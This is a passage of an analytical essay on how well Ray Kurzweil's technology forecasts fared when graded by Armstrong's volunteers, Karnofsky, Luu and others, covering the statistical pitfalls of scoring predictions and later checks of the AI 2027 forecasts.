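In 2014, Armstrong and colleagues called the 42% success rate impressive because many of the predictions were quite specific. They took the gap between that figure and the score Kurzweil gave himself as a sign that he makes poor use of feedback. They advised readers to pay more attention to his model, in which computing keeps growing exponentially, than to his subjective judgement.

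### Whether 42% is impressive

Their example of a specific prediction is that people would harvest idle computing power on the Internet to create "virtual parallel supercomputers with human brain hardware capacity". They think such detail sometimes caused a prediction to fail, which is fair because each added detail gives a grader another reason to reject it. But they concede that specificity is very difficult to judge in hindsight, and they call their own view of it subjective.

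Armstrong had argued in *Assessing Kurzweil* that even 30% accuracy would be much better than chance, because the predictions were not yes-or-no questions. When a commenter asked what the chance rate was and how he would calculate it, Armstrong replied that there was no decent way to establish one, but that the predictions he had looked at seemed better than those of a "dart throwing chimp". Another commenter thought chance was the wrong standard, because anyone who knows that the Earth will stay in orbit can beat randomly generated claims.

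Commenters suggested comparing Kurzweil's record with other people's. One proposed that Kurzweil write predictions for 2023 and that non-experts say at once which ones they believed. Someone objected that thinking of a prediction is much of the work, so agreeing with it afterwards is a lesser achievement. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil the gory details*, Armstrong's post about his methods, suggested as a comparison a 1998 book by Joseph McMoneagle, who claimed to foresee the future by psychic "remote viewing". McMoneagle had predicted that the average computer of 2008 would have 128 megabytes of memory and that an AIDS vaccine would exist by that year. The book would be a good control because, if psychic powers add nothing, McMoneagle's score would show how well a forecaster can do with general knowledge and luck. Nobody seems to have graded his predictions.

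The nearest thing to a baseline is Holden Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), which reported on the nonfiction predictions of three science fiction writers. The consultancy Arb Research had collected and scored the predictions and rated the difficulty of each from 1 to 5. The figures below cover only predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead, and leave out ambiguous cases and near misses.

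| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Share correct | Correct among difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Asimov | 23 | 29 | 44% | 10 of 21 |
| Arthur C. Clarke | 129 | 148 | 47% | 14 of 24 |
| Robert Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 32% | 1 of 17 |

Excluding the "cannot decide" grades, 48% of the direct volunteers' assessments favoured Kurzweil, about level with Asimov and Clarke, who were looking at least three times as far ahead. Karnofsky also cites a 2002 paper in which 45% of the forecasts in Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's *The Year 2000* were judged accurate. These comparisons suggest that 42% is fairly ordinary, but they are rough because the graders and their standards differed. Karnofsky himself says that no clear benchmark exists.

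Heinlein got nearly a third of his predictions right, but almost none of the difficult ones. Nobody has published difficulty ratings for Kurzweil's 172 statements, so his total could hide a similar pattern. Luu found this pattern in the different list of predictions that he graded, where the correct ones tended to be boring, such as a forecast that no giant economic collapse would stop growth. He argues that a forecaster should not get extra credit for boldness if only the safe predictions come true.

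### Predictions with a common cause

Many of the 172 statements, like the paragraphs in Armstrong's trial, are far from independent, as another commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* pointed out. Kurzweil told Science Friday that he had made most of his predictions using a single chart of how much computation a dollar buys.

A standard formula shows how much this could matter. Suppose there are *n* statements, and the average correlation between the outcomes of any two is ρ. For estimating a forecaster's general success rate, they are worth only as much as this number of independent statements:

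n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

If the correlation between statements were 0.05, the 172 statements would carry about as much information as 18 independent ones, and the standard error of a score near 42% would be about 12 percentage points instead of 4. Nobody has measured the correlation, so 0.05 is only an illustration, and the commenter noted that the predictions do not all move together. Still, the audit contains less evidence about Kurzweil's skill than 172 independent statements would.

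### Feedback and the model

The conclusion about feedback is plausible, but Kurzweil's score for himself is only indirect evidence for it. A forecaster could grade himself generously in public and still learn from his mistakes. How he treats a forecast after it fails would be better evidence.

Luu cites Kurzweil's 2001 claim that people were adding almost half a year to the human life span every year and would be adding more than a year within ten years. By Luu's figures, life expectancy was growing by about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. By 2016 Kurzweil had moved his predicted date to 2029. In a 2025 interview, which TWiT's *Beyond AGI* summarises, he gave 2032 as the date for "diligent" people and said that they currently got back about four months a year, which is less than he claimed in 2001. The two figures may not measure the same thing, and the summary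 is AI-written, with human editing. Even so, Kurzweil seems to have kept his method and moved the date, which fits what Armstrong and colleagues suspected, though this is only one forecast.

Armstrong and colleagues accept only part of Kurzweil's model. They apply a "counterfactual resiliency check", in which they imagine that history had gone slightly differently and ask whether the model would still have worked. Kurzweil extends his law to the evolution of life and to technology before computers. But meteor impacts could have delayed evolution by millions of years, and a second, worse Black Death could have ruined Europe before the Renaissance. A law that fixes the pace of such events contradicts a lot of accepted science and history, so they consider the broad version almost certainly wrong. The version limited to modern computing passes the check, because they find it hard to imagine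 the last fifty years of technological civilisation without exponential growth in computing.

They then say that Kurzweil's results validate this narrower model. This is their weakest inference, because few of the 172 statements concern capacity or price, so a combined score does not show whether the successes came from the trend or from Kurzweil's guesses about people. To find out, someone would have to grade the statements about speed and price separately.

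The paper also uses "judgement" for two different skills. It faults Kurzweil's judgement because of how he graded his old predictions, but a reader deciding whether to trust him wants to know how well he makes new ones. The 42%, which the paper calls impressive, is better evidence of that.

Luu has doubts even about the computing trend. He says Kurzweil expected "double exponential" growth in computer performance, with the growth rate itself rising, when universities were already teaching undergraduates that the gains from smaller transistors would soon slow. Kurzweil now describes his chart, in the Science Friday interview, as "an absolutely straight line on a logarithmic graph". That describes ordinary exponential growth, which has a constant growth rate, not a rising one.

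### The 2020 repeat

In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, which come from the same book. He divided them into 105 statements. Thirty-four people graded them, 24 of whom graded all 105. They made 3,078 assessments, or about 29 per statement, compared with three in 2013.

Armstrong changed the grading rules slightly. He dropped the two-year grace period and told graders to ignore the effects of the COVID-19 pandemic. He also told them to use their intuition where Kurzweil's words were ambiguous, without the earlier warning against giving him the benefit of the doubt. Dropping the grace period made the grading stricter, and the change on ambiguity probably made it more lenient.

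Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 did much worse than those for 2009. About half of the assessments were "false", and only about a quarter were "true" or "weakly true". Before seeing the results, one reader wrote down a guess by shifting the 2009 results towards "false", and was still too optimistic.

Each statement had so many grades that Armstrong could measure how much the graders agreed. He used the standard deviation, which is how far the grades for a statement typically lie from their average. It is 0 if everybody gives the same grade, 1.4 if all five grades are equally common, and 2 if half the graders choose 1 and half choose 5. The average for the 105 statements was 0.97. It would have been nearly 1.5 if people had graded at random in the same overall proportions, so they agreed a good deal more than chance would explain.

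An average standard deviation of 0.97 can reflect very different kinds of disagreement. If half the graders call a statement weakly true and half call it weakly false, the standard deviation is 1. If 32 graders call it false and two call it true, the standard deviation is 0.94, even though nearly all the graders agree.

The graders were unanimous on five statements, and marked all five "false". At least four of these concerned virtual presence or touch. Among the five were predictions that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images projected through displays at the eye, that a fully convincing "tactile environment" would be widely available, and that people would commonly use this technology for medical examinations and sex. The third prediction could hardly be true if the technology did not exist, so one mistaken belief about virtual reality produced several failures.

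The most successful statement, with an average grade of 1.3, was that the human underclass would still be an issue. Armstrong defended it, saying that many people in 1999 expected utopian changes. The second most successful was that people would use nearly unbreakable encryption but privacy would remain a major issue. He thought this prediction was clearly non-trivial. Both are at least partly predictions that an existing problem would continue, so they fit Luu's complaint about safe successes better than they fit Kurzweil's reputation for boldness.

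#### Right but late?

Some people had suggested that Kurzweil was right about the future but wrong about the dates, and that most of his predictions for 2009 had come true by 2019. The support Armstrong linked to was a forum discussion, not a new set of grades.

A commenter suggested that Kurzweil's predictions might come true ten years late, or might take twice as long as he expects. He made the 2009 predictions in 1999, so they would come true in 2019 in either case and can't be used to tell which hypothesis is right. The 2019 predictions would come true in 2029 under the first hypothesis and in 2039 under the second. The commenter gave the first a probability of 15% and the second 25%.

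Armstrong doubted that the delays would be so consistent. He also noted that most of the predictions, once true, will probably stay true, so Kurzweil's score should rise over time anyway. A better score in 2029 would therefore not be enough to show that Kurzweil was ten years early. Many of the predictions would have to come true close to that year.

The evidence so far is mixed. In 2020 one commenter thought Kurzweil had overestimated change in hardware and biology but had done better on software, since speech recognition and translation apps had recently become good enough for ordinary use. In 2022 Luu found that cables were still nowhere near disappearing and saw no meaningful use of robotic legs for paraplegics. Remote teaching and meetings became the norm in 2020, as Kurzweil had predicted for 2019, but because of the pandemic. A commenter observed that people could have moved most classes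 online about ten years earlier but had not wanted to.

### Luu, Karnofsky and the pooled shares

Karnofsky used both of Armstrong's exercises. He compared the total of "true" and "weakly true" grades with the total of "false" and "weakly false" ones, and rated Kurzweil's record somewhere between "mediocre" and "fine". He thought Kurzweil had been too aggressive overall but had some notable hits. Karnofsky's larger aim was to show that forecasts about advanced AI deserve serious attention, which did not require past futurists to have been very accurate.

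Luu objected that Karnofsky was rounding up. He argued that a prediction that deserves any grade other than "true" is false when read as written. He also objected that people mistake percentages of the pooled assessments for percentages of the statements.

The same share of "true" assessments can reflect different levels of agreement about individual statements. If ten people grade ten statements, and four call every statement true while the other six call every statement false, 40% of the assessments are "true", but no statement is judged true by a majority. If all ten instead call the same four statements true and the rest false, the share is still 40%, but those four statements are unanimously judged true.

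Luu goes too far in calling the pooled figure "nonsensical". If every grader assesses every statement, the figure is the probability that a randomly chosen grader accepts a randomly chosen statement, which is a reasonable measure of how well the predictions did. Graders chose which statements to skip, which is part of Luu's complaint, but in 2020 they made 86% of all possible assessments. When Armstrong removed the four people who had left gaps partway through their lists, the results did not change to two significant figures.

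Luu preferred to average the grades for each statement and round to the nearest grade. By this method, only three of the 105 statements (about 3%) are "true", compared with a pooled share of 12%. But the share that is "false" also falls, from about half to 30%, because averaging moves disputed statements towards the middle of the scale. A few opposing grades can keep a statement out of the end categories. If 29 of 34 graders call a statement true and five call it false, the average is 1.59, which rounds to "weakly true".

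A reply on LessWrong made a similar point about outliers and recounted the 2019 data after removing nine graders with substantial gaps.

| Rule for counting a statement as true | Statements out of 105 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Average grade below 1.5 | 3 | 3% |
| Average grade below 2 | 8 | 8% |
| Median grade is "true" | 6 | 6% |
| Commonest grade is "true" | 14 | 13% |

The last rule gives nearly the same figure as the pooled share, but it can count a statement as true when most graders reject it. For example, "True" was the most common grade for a prediction about cochlear implants, even though many graders chose 4 or 5, apparently because they disagreed about what "widely used" meant. Under any of these rules, graders firmly accepted few of the statements, as Luu argues. Karnofsky's more favorable verdict on the 2019 predictions depends on giving credit for "weakly true".

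Luu's criticism fits the 2013 exercise less well. He says the skipping was an even worse problem there, but the direct volunteers made only three mistakes in following their random lists. He also credits Armstrong with grading every statement, but Olivia Schaefer did that. His stronger objection is that three grades per statement are too few for a reliable average or median. This is a good reason to use the pooled share for 2013 and not to read it as a count of true statements.

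Luu also distrusts LessWrong readers as graders, and cites a popular comment on the site that he considers obviously wrong. According to the reply, nearly half of the 2020 graders were publicly named, and many of them have written enough online for anyone to assess their thinking. As a safeguard, Arb Research offered critics $5 for every entry in its spreadsheet that they persuaded it to change.

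#### Where Luu's 7% comes from

Luu got his own figure for Kurzweil, 7%, by grading a Wikipedia list of predictions from several books, with dates from 1985 to 2019, rather than by regrading Armstrong's statements. He counted four of 59 as correct. Counting three more that he thought arguable as correct would make it seven of 62, or 11%.

Luu also required every part of a prediction to be true, as the strictest reader in Armstrong's trial had. Kurzweil had said that people would use personal computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books. Luu accepted only the book-sized computers, so he marked the whole prediction wrong. He left some predictions out of the total because he considered them too poorly defined to grade. One was that a $1,000 computer would perform a trillion calculations per second, which he called technically true but based on a poor measure of performance. That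 prediction is among those that follow most directly from Kurzweil's model, so Luu's 7% figure is weak evidence about whether the model works.

### Recent claims and newer forecasts

Nobody seems to have published a comparable regrading of Kurzweil since 2022, and he still cites his own score. According to TWiT, he said in 2025 that 86% of his 147 predictions for 2009 "were correct within one year". His 2010 report had allowed up to a couple of years, so the 2025 claim is stricter, with no new count to support it.

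In early 2026 the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, repeated the 86% figure in the Metatrends article *Ray Kurzweil, The Man Who Predicted the Future (with 86% Accuracy)*. Diamandis wrote that Kurzweil had been right about both what would happen and when. He mentioned that the figure came from Kurzweil's own report, but not that outside graders had reached much lower figures. He also used the article to invite readers to an event with Kurzweil, which they could attend by buying 100 copies of Diamandis's new book.

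Some newer forecasters have made their work easier to check. *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025, included numerical predictions about AI. Two of its authors graded the first of them in February 2026, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026). Daniel Kokotajlo had also been a grader in Armstrong's 2020 exercise. The two estimated how fast the world was moving compared with the scenario, rather than judging whether each numerical prediction was true. They put it at about 65% of the predicted pace, then raised the estimate to about 75% in July. This method measures lateness directly, whereas Armstrong's scale can only record a late prediction as some degree of false.

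Their method does not remove the other difficulties. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions, though they published the numbers in a spreadsheet. They had predicted that coding agents would take instructions through workplace chat programs such as Slack, and they counted this as correct in "spirit", though they doubted that people used the agents that way much. The total also depends on how they combine the results. Averaging over individual predictions gives 75% for the February data, while their preferred figure is about 65%.

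Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked *AI 2027* and forecasts by superforecasters (people with excellent records on geopolitical questions), AI researchers, company leaders and the public against 18 months of events. Many of the forecasters had given numbers for the same quantities in advance, so Todd could see who came closest without judging in hindsight how hard each question had been. Todd had forecast that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most forecasts, but AI had solved 94% by September. Todd estimates that AI has progressed at 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, but still ranks the scenario among the most accurate forecasts because most of the others expected AI to improve much more slowly than it did.
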